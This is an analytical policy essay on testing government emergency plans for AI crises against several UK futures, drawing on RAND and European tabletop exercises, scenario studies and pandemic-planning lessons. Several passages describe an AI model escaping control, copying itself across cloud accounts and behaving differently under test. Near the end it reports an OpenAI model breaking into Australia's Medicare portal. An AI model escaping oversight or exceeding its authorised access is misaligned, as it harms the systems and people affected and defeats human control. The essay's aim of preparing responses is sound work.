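Rating every combination would be impractical. The 65 capabilities, 28 crises and five worlds make 9,100 combinations, each needing several ratings, and the pilot had only enough expert time to cover a fifth of its list. Testing a single plan is manageable. For example, the shutdown order has four assumptions, so testing it in one crisis across five worlds takes 20 judgements, or 40 with two coders, who could finish in a few days.

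The test would also need dates, so that officials can score each plan against the year in which its crisis starts. In Augmented Growth, for instance, cooperation comes only after accidents and misuse, so a plan for the first such accident can't rely on it. Scoring that plan against the world as it stands in 2030 would overrate it.

Mengesha and colleagues map the capabilities that crises require. They deliberately leave it to others to audit what a particular state has and to decide when a government should start investing. They add that their ratings can be used to rank capabilities but are too coarse for dividing a budget between, say, biological and cyber threats. They also acknowledge that different researchers would have produced a different library of crises. A department could allow for that by writing one or two crises of its own, based on the assumptions that worry it most.

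### Twenty policies for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations coded policies against the five futures in its *The future of AI*, without using crises as an intermediate step. In Plateau, progress slows and AI settles into narrower uses. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China are rivals. In Diplomacy, an international agreement follows a serious incident. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development.

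CFG built them by listing 25 factors, cutting the list to nine, and treating each factor as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with comments from 20 outside experts, none with a direct industry affiliation.

For the policy report, the think tank listed over forty options. Seven staff members independently scored each for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and noted the futures in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire. They also recorded their overall confidence and voted for their top ten. Twenty options remained, including a unified European capital market, AI-powered cyber defence and a "CERN for AI", a joint research institution modelled on the particle physics laboratory.

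CFG gives a short statement on the robustness of each surviving option. One option is to invest in industries that AI will need in order to affect the physical world, such as advanced manufacturing and robotics. CFG considers this most valuable in Big AI, important in Arms Race, useful in Plateau and a source of bargaining power in Diplomacy, but "less relevant in Takeoff where rapid automation may bypass traditional industrial partnerships".

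This candid statement shows how weak the standard for "robust" is. The option passed although its authors expect it to lose much of its value in one of the five futures. Partnership with countries such as Japan and Canada also passed, even though diplomacy may be too slow for Takeoff. An option seems to have passed if it had some value in nearly every future and did no great harm in any. That is a fair standard for an investment programme, but an emergency plan has to work when the emergency happens, and "moderate value" against an escaped model may amount to failure.

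The scoring also treated each option separately. CFG acknowledges that its framework doesn't capture how the options depend on one another, yet it warns governments against adopting only some of them because missing components undermine the whole. If that warning is right, twenty separate assessments can't show that the full package is robust, let alone the part of it that Europe eventually adopts.

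### Scoring one's own futures

The staff who scored the options worked for the organisation that wrote the futures, so they knew the storylines well, whereas workshop participants often have an hour to absorb them. But authors also know which policies a storyline was meant to call for, and they are unlikely to notice a future they missed.

The overlap extended beyond staffing, since CFG took part of its long list from the same scenario work. CFG describes the futures as a way of both finding and testing options, but options suggested by five futures will tend to do well in those five. Statisticians avoid the equivalent mistake by testing a model on data they didn't use to build it.

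Choices made while writing the futures can also bias the scores. CFG left out a future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse because it found misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought the combination unlikely. Research into making open models harder to misuse was then rated "critical" in Plateau, the future where such models spread most widely. The rating may well be correct, but leaving out that combination made a low rating less likely.

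Each of the five futures has two endings, and a single verdict for Plateau has to cover two very different ones. In one, AI becomes cheap, useful and fairly safe. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards of an open model, hackers use uncensored versions of it for ransomware attacks, and American authorities contain one breach by shutting down infected machines at a cost of billions.

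Testing an option against another team's futures takes little work and can reverse a result. CFG expects AI-ready industries to matter less in its Takeoff scenario. The Government Office for Science has a scenario with the same name and nearly the same technology, set beyond 2030. It expects a country's economic power to depend on its share of the AI and robotics supply chain, or on its ability to relieve the bottlenecks that limit AI's effects. The option would support those industries, so the two scenarios lead to opposite conclusions about it.

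Mengesha and colleagues did better on this point because they tested their crises against worlds that a government had written for other purposes, but they still chose the crises and did the coding themselves. A department could have one group write the worlds, another write the plan, and a third score the plan without knowing which result the plan's owner hopes for.

### Plans for one severe world

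Requiring measures to be useful in every future favours those that help a little everywhere and excludes those that matter enormously in only one. CFG included only options that are useful in more than one future, and says that important but highly scenario-specific measures may therefore be missing. None of its twenty options is a plan for responding to a crisis.

The excluded measures may matter most to emergency planners. Neither the shutdown order nor manual services met the minimum standard in Take-Off, so a government would need a third plan for that world. Suppose that plan is a reserve of simple control equipment for the power grid, which costs 1 unit and stays disconnected until needed. If a severe crisis occurs in Take-Off, the reserve has a one in four chance of preventing 200 units of harm, an average benefit of 50. In the other four worlds it would go unused. A rival training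 programme also costs 1 unit and brings benefits of 1.5 in every world.

An all-world test keeps the training and drops the reserve. Yet if p is the chance that the severe crisis happens, the reserve has the higher expected value whenever

50p − 1 > 0.5, or p > 3%.

Even two experts who put that chance as far apart as 5% and 40% should both choose the reserve. The regret rule also favours it, because going without the reserve in a Take-Off crisis leads to a regret of 48.5 units, while buying it in any other case leads to a regret of only 1.5.

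Counting crises produces the same bias as counting worlds. The pilot rates only seven of the 28 crises in the library as existential. A capability that was indispensable in all seven and useless otherwise could therefore never score above 25%, and would rank below one that was mildly helpful in eight lesser emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues include the worst-case rule partly for this reason. They found only one family of capabilities that was needed in existential crises but not in global catastrophes: containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure, which includes the shutdown order.

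However, there is a good argument for the all-world test. If a plan needs to work in only one future, a frightening enough future can justify almost any plan. If the harm in the example were 20,000 units instead of 200, the reserve would be worth buying at a probability of 0.03%, and no expert can tell 0.03% from 0.003%. Governments can't afford to prepare for every disaster they can imagine. A plan designed for Take-Off may also be useless there, because a system that outperforms every expert could find a way around it.

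So the exception needs conditions. Mengesha and colleagues name two criteria for setting priorities: value across many futures and low-cost protection against the most severe ones. A department could keep a separate list for each. To join the second list, a plan should be cheap, the crisis it addresses should be possible as narrated in the world concerned, and someone other than its author should judge that it has a real chance of working there. Its owner should also publish the probability at which it stops being worth the money. Failing in Slow Burn should not count against it, since nobody would need it there.

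## What experiments and crisis exercises show

Stress testing assumes that people judge a plan better after working through several futures, but researchers have rarely checked this. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all of which used students. In one, business students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, while in another, psychology students became more sure.

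### Scenarios compared with forecasts

The most direct support for stress testing comes from an experiment with a comparison group. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a decision tool that encouraged them to explore a large set of strategies, but some worked with scenarios and others with forecasts. Those who used scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a strategy that performed well across the full range of uncertainties.

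Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways but chose differently. According to Columbia Climate School's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the project had set out to test a more ambitious idea, that scenarios help people design additional and adaptive options. The result therefore gives a department some reason to think that officials who have studied several scenarios will choose better between a shutdown order and manual services, but less reason to think they will come up with the third plan that Take-Off requires.

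Gong and colleagues think the difference arose largely because people with scenarios paid more attention to worst-case futures. A workshop that makes the worst futures vivid may therefore push officials towards the worst-case rule, and so towards manual services, without anyone deciding to adopt that rule.

### Experts before and after a workshop

Phadnis and colleagues ran one-day workshops with working experts at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. The participants included company executives, government planners and academics, who knew that the host would use their views in planning for the next 30 years.

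The organisers split the experts at random between three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of employers in each. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario, and each member divided 100 points among the proposed investments and vetoed the wasteful ones. In the afternoon, the groups compared results and looked for robust investments, meaning those useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none. For the first two workshops, the experts gave their own recommendations, and their confidence in them, before the workshop, after the morning session and at the end.

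The experts' confidence barely changed overall. At the port, it averaged 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% afterwards, even though they revised 198 of 285 judgements. Some became more certain and others less, so a department shouldn't count on scenarios to correct overconfidence.

The morning sessions predictably moved the port experts' opinions towards their groups' findings. When experts revised their view of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% of all changes. Experts revised only about 37% of the judgements they had been certain of, compared with 71% of all judgements.

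The British toolkit's workshops also give each group a single scenario. Officials will probably think better of the shutdown order after a morning on Slow Burn and worse of it after a morning on Take-Off. If only one group briefs the minister, the scenario it was given may determine its advice.

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. After they compared scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. Comparing scenarios may therefore make officials more open to adaptive plans.

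The workshops are weaker evidence than the fishery experiment because they had no control group. A day of discussion with other experts could change people's answers even without scenarios. The people whose votes marked an investment as useful were also the people whose later opinions those votes were meant to explain. The federal agency's 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, so they are not independent, though the statistical test assumed they were.

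Other results are mixed. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that participants in four companies shifted towards more intuitive decision-making. It's unclear whether that is an improvement for emergency planners, who write plans partly so that nobody has to rely on intuition during an emergency.

Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, people who received best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales figures made poorer decisions than people who had only the figures. Those given scenarios focused on the one that fitted the latest figure and discounted the other. Officials who meet just after a serious AI incident could do the same with the Take-Off and Slow Burn scenarios.

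None of the participants in these studies was managing an emergency. The transport experts are better stand-ins for officials than students are, because they had relevant experience and were advising on real public investments. But they weren't accountable for their recommendations, and they were thinking about the next 30 years. Their behaviour is some evidence of how officials might write a contingency plan months in advance, but it is very little evidence of how a minister would use one with six hours to act and incomplete information.

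### A day with five futures in Ottawa

Exercises come closer to those conditions, although one of the best documented was mainly a discussion. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met for a day in Ottawa. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explain that they combined five levels of AI progress with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, then picked five of the 30 resulting futures.

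In AI Stall, progress nearly stops but adoption continues. In Precarious Precipice, AI is one breakthrough away from human-level ability in all areas. The other three futures contain superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. Two or more rivals each control such a system in one future, a single company or state controls it in another, and nobody can control it in the last.

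The day produced lists of risks and policies but no assessment of any existing Canadian plan. Participants who discussed AI Stall warned that security services might miss important changes because of institutional inertia. The wider recommendations included international monitoring of AI capabilities, with preset triggers for a response.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the possible policies into "no regrets" measures, which would probably help in all or several futures, and "necessary bets", which one future would require. They argue that governments may need to implement both kinds as soon as possible, because the cost is modest compared with the stakes. But some of the bets conflict. Those for AI Stall include rapid AI adoption with fewer regulatory obstacles, while those for Precarious Precipice include international limits on overall adoption, if needed. A government can't carry out both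 at once, so it would be better to prepare them as contingency plans, each with its own trigger.

The last future also shows how a scenario can determine a test's result in advance. It assumes that once an uncontrollable superintelligence can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it, so any emergency plan that starts after that point fails by assumption. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also propose plans for catching such a system earlier, including isolating its data centre and, if necessary, shutting down large parts of the internet. An exercise to test those plans would have to start at that earlier stage and leave the ending open.

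### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run the largest of these series of AI exercises, called "Infinite Potential". Girven, who writes for the team, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a Chinese crash programme to build human-level AI, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a biological threat.

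The scenario closest to an escaped model is Robot Insurgency, which four groups played from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour meeting in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers. A huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer networks worldwide.

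The players could not settle on a response because the right one depended on who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation, including around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. Doing one would have made the other very hard. They did find some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

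This gives an escaped model more time to copy itself before a shutdown order. People may notice the damage first and need much longer to discover that the model is causing it, and ministers can't issue the order until they know. The week in Robot Insurgency was the designers' choice, though, not a measurement. To measure how long a government takes, officials would have to run a drill in which they call the actual duty officers and wait for the actual lawyers. The rehearsals in Sobel's proposed clause could provide some of that evidence.

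Players in all four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They expected to need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications that officials would use to organise the response. Two groups discussed what the public should do but didn't reach a consensus. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, and others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the response depended on.

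The players concluded that the United States had neither worked out a response plan nor built the capabilities to carry one out. They were not given ready-made playbooks. Smith and colleagues leave that to future runs, and even then the players might only critique the playbooks.

The players' backgrounds also limit the findings. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government staff or senior officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the same group. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Analysts can spot gaps in a plan, but they are less likely than officials to know which department would refuse to act without written authority.

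Four runs are enough to reveal common problems. A problem that half of all groups would run into has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of appearing at least once in four independent runs, compared with 34% for one that only a tenth of groups would run into. Agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all faced nearly the same script, which the designers wrote with loss of control in mind.

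### Officials and allies in a crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of exercises with more suitable players, 15 to 20 senior officials per session in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members in a crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was, and acting against the developer meant opposing a company their government had publicly supported.

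Halfway through the exercise, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials lost their influence over the first developer because nobody could recall the new model. This is close to a stress test, since AI capability stayed the same while access changed, as might happen if a world resembling Transformation Economy began to resemble Open Frontier. A department could copy the design by giving players its shutdown order in the first half and changing one of the order's assumptions in the second.

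Slow decisions and poor coordination recur in other exercises. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, seven groups faced a simulated Chinese campaign that exploited public anger about AI and led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify the attacker and agree on a response in time to help, and state officials lacked clear communication with federal agencies. FDD (2026), a brief from an American think tank, reports similar problems in a NATO exercise on combined cyber, physical and information attacks, where ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants in the NATO exercise joined remotely from their own countries, as they might have to in a real emergency.

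The US government held its first exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts spent four hours on a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. Their work fed into a response playbook due later that year, so this exercise also came before the plan. AI companies run their own exercises too, but a company exercising alone can't test whether a ministry would respond if the company contacted it. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that OpenAI told Axios its teams work through a range of possible scenarios.

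### Writing the plan into a story

A planner can look for missing steps in a plan before gathering players for an exercise. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible, concrete story in which a proposal makes the world better, while repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each actor is following its incentives. If the story works only because a rival government ignores its own interests, the proposal's supporters need to defend that assumption.

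The group, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, found such a gap in its own work. It wanted its next story to include an agreement between the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing, the group realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. It added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop this technology, and also changed its real policy priorities.

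The same method also reveals a gap in the shutdown order. Suppose the developer reports the escape at hour 12, and the minister orders a cloud provider to shut the model down at hour 15. The provider asks which of its customers' machines to switch off. The developer knows what its model looks like but not which account the model has rented, and the provider doesn't routinely inspect what its customers run. The provider could switch off a whole region, but it wants protection from lawsuits first. By the time the lawyers agree, the model has opened accounts elsewhere. So the plan needs a way to find the right machines, legal protection for providers that act in good faith, and someone to keep searching after the first shutdown.

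A story can't show how likely its events are. The AI Futures Project warns that vivid detail can make a story seem more probable than it is, and calls anchoring on one story perhaps the biggest risk of the method. The writer also controls every character, so a writer who likes the plan can have the provider comply within minutes. A colleague with no stake in the plan should decide what the other actors do.

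### Playing a plan in five worlds

An experiment with a control group can show whether scenarios change what people choose. An exercise can show that nobody has the authority to act, or that a decision takes longer than the crisis allows. A story can expose a step that the plan's author forgot. But a crisis exercise usually plays out in a single future. Robot Insurgency, for example, is set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's, so even success in every run would not have shown that a plan was robust across different futures. The Ottawa workshop covered five futures, but its participants had no common plan to test in them.

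Combining an experiment with an exercise would provide better evidence. A department could set the same escape in each of the five UK worlds and have eight groups play each one. Four groups, chosen at random, would receive the shutdown order, and the other four would improvise. Any large difference between the two sets of groups would probably be due to the plan. That makes 40 runs, or 960 player hours if each run lasts two hours and has 12 players, which is less than RAND managed in about a year.

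Finding 480 suitable players would be harder, since even RAND filled most of its Robot Insurgency seats with analysts. A department with fewer officials to spare could start with Open Frontier and Take-Off, the two worlds where it expects the order to fail. That would take 16 runs and 192 players, and would show whether the order fails for the expected reasons.

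## What the record of government plans shows

No government seems to have carried out a contingency plan for a runaway AI system yet, so the record comes from other emergencies, for which planners also had to guess what conditions they would face. Britain's pandemic plan is a well-documented case in which they guessed wrong.

### Britain's influenza plan

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues note. When Covid-19 arrived, the government was still using a pandemic strategy from 2011. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* called that strategy outdated and too inflexible to adapt.

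The strategy assumed that the disease would be influenza. NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, lists the flaws that the Inquiry found in the UK's risk assessment. The first is this reliance on a single scenario, and the second is that planners concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.

Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, and people without symptoms could pass it on. Mengesha and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate this made the response ineffective. Some simple arithmetic shows how much can depend on one assumption about a disease. Let R be the number of people each infected person would normally infect, and let a be the share of those infections that happen while the person has no symptoms. If everyone isolates perfectly once they feel ill, each case still infects R × a others, so the outbreak shrinks only if

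R × a < 1.

Suppose R is 3. If a tenth of infections come from people without symptoms, each case infects 0.3 others and the outbreak dies out. If half do, each case infects 1.5 others and the outbreak grows, however well officials carry out the plan. These numbers are invented, but they show why a plan that works against one disease can fail against another that is equally infectious.

Officials had been preparing for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of each risk. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK and devolved governments stop relying on single scenarios of this kind and assess a wider range (*About this module*).

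A wider range of scenarios would probably have helped, but only if they differed in relevant ways, such as whether people without symptoms could spread the disease. Five scenarios about five strains of influenza could all have missed that possibility and still met a requirement for several scenarios. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also found faults that more scenarios would not have fixed, such as a weak connection between the risk assessment and the strategy for dealing with the risk. A lack of rehearsal was not the problem either, since the Inquiry's *Module 1 report* includes a timeline of key exercises held between 2003 and 2018.

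### The government's response

The government has moved slowly on this recommendation. In a progress update, the UK government (2025) promised to review its risk assessment method, starting in late 2025, to look at how officials could give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. It had also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to test the country's capabilities against a broader range of scenarios.

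A year later the review was still under way. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), its yearly progress report, the Cabinet Office says it will put the lessons into practice from 2027. The report still describes one reasonable worst case for each risk, two years after the Inquiry advised against relying on such cases.

Pandemic planning itself has changed more. The Cabinet Office says its approach now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. That removes the dependence on influenza, but two respiratory diseases can still differ completely in when people become infectious, and so in whether they spread without symptoms. Planners therefore have to vary symptomless spread separately from the route of transmission, as they may well be doing.

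The government rejected the Inquiry's proposal for an independent statutory body to assess preparedness. It chose instead to have panels of outside experts, led by outside chairs, examine plans for the most serious risks. It ran a pilot in December 2025. Such a panel could serve as the independent scoring group suggested earlier.

According to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a later Inquiry report went further and put planning for multiple scenarios first among its ten lessons, on the grounds that decision-makers are better placed the more scenarios they have considered in advance. American experience suggests that considering many scenarios is not enough.

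### Fifteen scenarios, twelve of them about terrorism

The United States had 15 National Planning Scenarios, while Britain had one worst case for each risk. The Department of Homeland Security used the 15 scenarios to derive its Target Capabilities List, published in 2007, which set out what governments and emergency services should be able to do. As described earlier, the 12 terrorism scenarios skewed this list.

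Bias in the choice of scenarios carries over to capabilities because planners list what each scenario requires. A capability that many emergencies share, such as treating large numbers of injured people, will appear on the list whichever scenarios they use, but one needed only in an emergency they left out will not. Counting how many scenarios need each capability makes this worse, because the kind of emergency that makes up most of the set gets most of the weight.

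The scenarios also went out of date. Mengesha and colleagues say a fixed set from the mid-2000s was still shaping the list long after the threats had changed. They recommend reviewing any AI scenario library at signposts agreed in advance. This seems sensible, because the Government Office for Science had to redefine its capability scale after less than three years.

This case is weaker evidence than the British one. The skew is easy to count, but Mengesha and colleagues do not link it to any particular failed response. The case shows that a set of 15 scenarios can be narrow, but not how much harm the narrowness did.

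### Dutch flood planning

Dutch flood protection is the usual example of the alternative, "monitor-and-adapt" planning. Mengesha and colleagues say this approach has shaped Dutch flood protection, American defence planning and bank supervision. The adaptive pathways that Haasnoot and colleagues tried on the IJsselmeer come from the same tradition.

It is too early to judge the results. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the first major switch at the lake would not be due until the 2040s. A decade or two without a disaster is also poor evidence for a flood plan, because a country that builds for very rare floods should expect long quiet periods under almost any competent plan. And there is no otherwise identical country that planned for a single future to compare the Netherlands with.

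The Dutch case shows that a government can organise long-term planning around several futures. It is less clear that the same approach would work for AI. Flood planners can watch the sea rise over decades and have well-tested models for projecting it, while a government may have only a few years' warning of Take-Off, or none.

### How an AI emergency gets on the UK's list

British planning for acute risks, those that may need an emergency response, begins with the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Each risk has a lead department, which estimates its likelihood and impact and plans for it. For each catastrophic risk, the Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan that covers roles, the data officials will need, and when the Cabinet Office takes over. These are most of the parts a shutdown plan would need, so it matters a good deal whether the assessment includes an escaped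 AI model as a risk.

One obstacle is the assessment's time horizon. Mengesha and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2021 for the two-year limit mentioned earlier, but the Cabinet Office now describes assessing how likely a risk is to occur "within the next two to five years". The difference matters for AI because a two-year horizon starting in 2026 ends in 2028, before the leap in capability that begins in 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. A five-year horizon runs to 2031 and covers all five UK worlds, so an assessor using it could no longer dismiss a Take-Off emergency as too distant.

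The assessment also leaves out any risk with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, according to Mengesha and colleagues. They add that some forecasts now put extreme AI risks well above that threshold, so it need not exclude them. But when experts disagree about how likely a risk is, the threshold can make their disagreement decide whether the risk is included at all. In the earlier example of an escaped model and a flood, the more sceptical experts' estimate is exactly at the threshold. If they halved it, the assessment would leave out the escaped model, although the other group would still rank it far above the flood.

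The biggest obstacle is probably that the UK treats AI as a chronic risk. The original Resilience Action Plan (UK government, 2025) defines chronic risks as continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. It says the response to them tends to be a change in strategy, operations or policy, and that emergency responses are for acute risks. For example, climate change is a chronic risk that makes floods more frequent, while a flood is an acute risk with its own emergency plan.

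That distinction is reasonable, and officials could apply it to AI. Advances in AI would be a chronic driver, like climate change, and an escaped model would be an acute risk, like a flood. But Mengesha and colleagues find that the register treats AI only as a chronic driver. On that reading, the UK has the AI equivalent of a climate policy but not of a flood plan. No department has to write down who gives the shutdown order, because no acute risk on the register calls for such an order.

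Existing plans would still cover some of the damage. The government refreshed the public version of its register in 2026, with updates on digital failures, national disruption to data infrastructure and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an escaped model cut off the power, the plan for a power failure would apply whatever the cause. The government also works on resilience to all hazards, which would help hospitals and water companies run manually. None of this would help anyone find and stop the model. A model that copied itself quietly for a week without breaking anything might not activate any of these plans.

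Officials might also turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations in the most serious emergencies. Lawyers should determine in advance whether ministers could use it to direct a cloud provider within hours, before any visible damage. The Cabinet Office could raise this question in its current review of the Act, which it expects to report on in March 2027.

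### The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment

The government estimates the likelihood of every risk on the list, but it also checks directly what it could do in a crisis. Its National Capabilities Assessment examines how well prepared departments are for the reasonable worst cases in the official planning assumptions. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 national response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated red team, a group that deliberately looks for weaknesses in a plan or judgement, challenged the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science.

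Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment the UK's only current route to preparing for an acute AI crisis. It may be more limited than they suggest, because it measures capabilities against worst cases that the risk system has already produced. If that system treats AI only as a chronic risk, the assessors have no AI emergency to measure against. A department could score well on all 23 capabilities and still be unable to reach a cloud provider at night.

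The Cabinet Office's published account of the assessment mentions neither AI crises nor the five UK worlds. The findings are internal, so officials may have discussed both. They probably didn't use the current worlds systematically, because the government had scheduled the full assessment for January and February 2026 and the Government Office for Science didn't publish its new scenarios until June. The 2023 set was available, though. The same office worked on both the assessment and the scenarios, so the next assessment could easily use them.

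The government planned to have a broader red-teaming service ready by autumn 2026 that departments could use to test plans for particular risks. A department with a draft shutdown order could ask the service to test its plan against the future scenarios that the same office wrote, though it would then want someone else to choose a few more.

### After the change of government

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. He immediately dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes several AI policy functions moving to a new department at the centre of government.

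There is no public sign that this changed the capabilities assessment or the work on scenarios. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moves to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office is also responsible for the capabilities assessment, so the move could help by bringing people who know how fast a model can copy itself closer to the officials who know how quickly a ministry can act.

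The reorganisation could also use up six months, according to industry estimates reported by Raconteur. Raconteur also reports a warning from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Emergency plans are especially vulnerable to such disruption because they depend on named people and working telephone numbers. A plan that gave the abolished department a role needs rewriting even if every other assumption in it still holds.

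### What published AI plans take for granted

Researchers have gone further than governments in writing plans for AI emergencies. Most of their proposals were written before the 2026 UK worlds, so readers have to infer from each proposal's assumptions which futures it would suit.

The recommendations by Somani and colleagues suit a future in which a few developers closely monitor their own models. They report that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. They want governments to agree on criteria for recognising a loss of control, track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making companies report incidents. They acknowledge that people can modify open-source models without much oversight and that models may behave differently under test. The first weakness would make detection hardest in Open Frontier,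 and the second is the central problem in Take-Off.

Other proposals include a RAND outline for responding to loss of control, work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on AI security incidents, and an assessment by Wasil and colleagues of whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats. Mengesha and colleagues think these are detailed but cover too narrow a range of threats.

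Which country a plan belongs to matters as well as its subject. Mengesha and colleagues point out that cutting off computing power is easier where the computers are. In every UK world, an American shutdown order would reach far more of the relevant machines than a British one. In Take-Off, though, the US government is a partner of the companies that run the most advanced systems, so it would have the legal reach but also a strong reason to hesitate. The same plan can therefore get different results in Washington and London in the same world, so a British department can't simply adopt an American plan that has passed its tests.

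Some proposals rely on international help. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House that found governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, rather than beforehand. This fits Augmented Growth, where accidents push allies into cooperating. A plan that depends on a crisis to create these networks will be of little use in the first AI crisis, though it may be ready by the second.

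| Plan or proposal | What has to be true | UK world where it looks weakest | Who would raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues' recommendations | Developers watch their models closely and share what they find | Open Frontier | Mainly the developer |
| Mandatory reporting of AI incidents | A known developer notices the incident, and the government can act on the report | Open Frontier | The developer |
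| Sobel's shutdown clause | The AI counts as "used or deployed" and runs in a data centre within legal reach | Take-Off | The developer or the operator of the affected network |
| Cooperation that begins during a crisis | Other states agree to help in time | Take-Off | Any government |
| Manual services | Staff can still do the work without AI | Take-Off | Anyone who sees the damage |

The third column is a judgement based on the narratives, and someone who knows the plans better might place them differently. In Open Frontier, reporting rules are a problem because many of the people running capable models are not the developers who would have to report. In Take-Off, the developer is easy to identify, but it may have dismissed the warning signs, as the leading companies do in that narrative.

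Reporting rules are also only part of a plan. California's law on AI incidents has been in force since January 2026, and New York's applies from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues observe that such laws depend on the government being able to work out what happened, contain the incident and repair the damage, but do not specify how it would do so.

### How long notice took in Australia

Most of the plans in the table depend on a developer noticing a problem and quickly telling the government. A 2026 incident in Australia tested that assumption. OpenAI was running an unreleased model without all the safeguards of its public products, and had set it to research medical spending. The model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

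IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

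| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
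| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies know | 92 |

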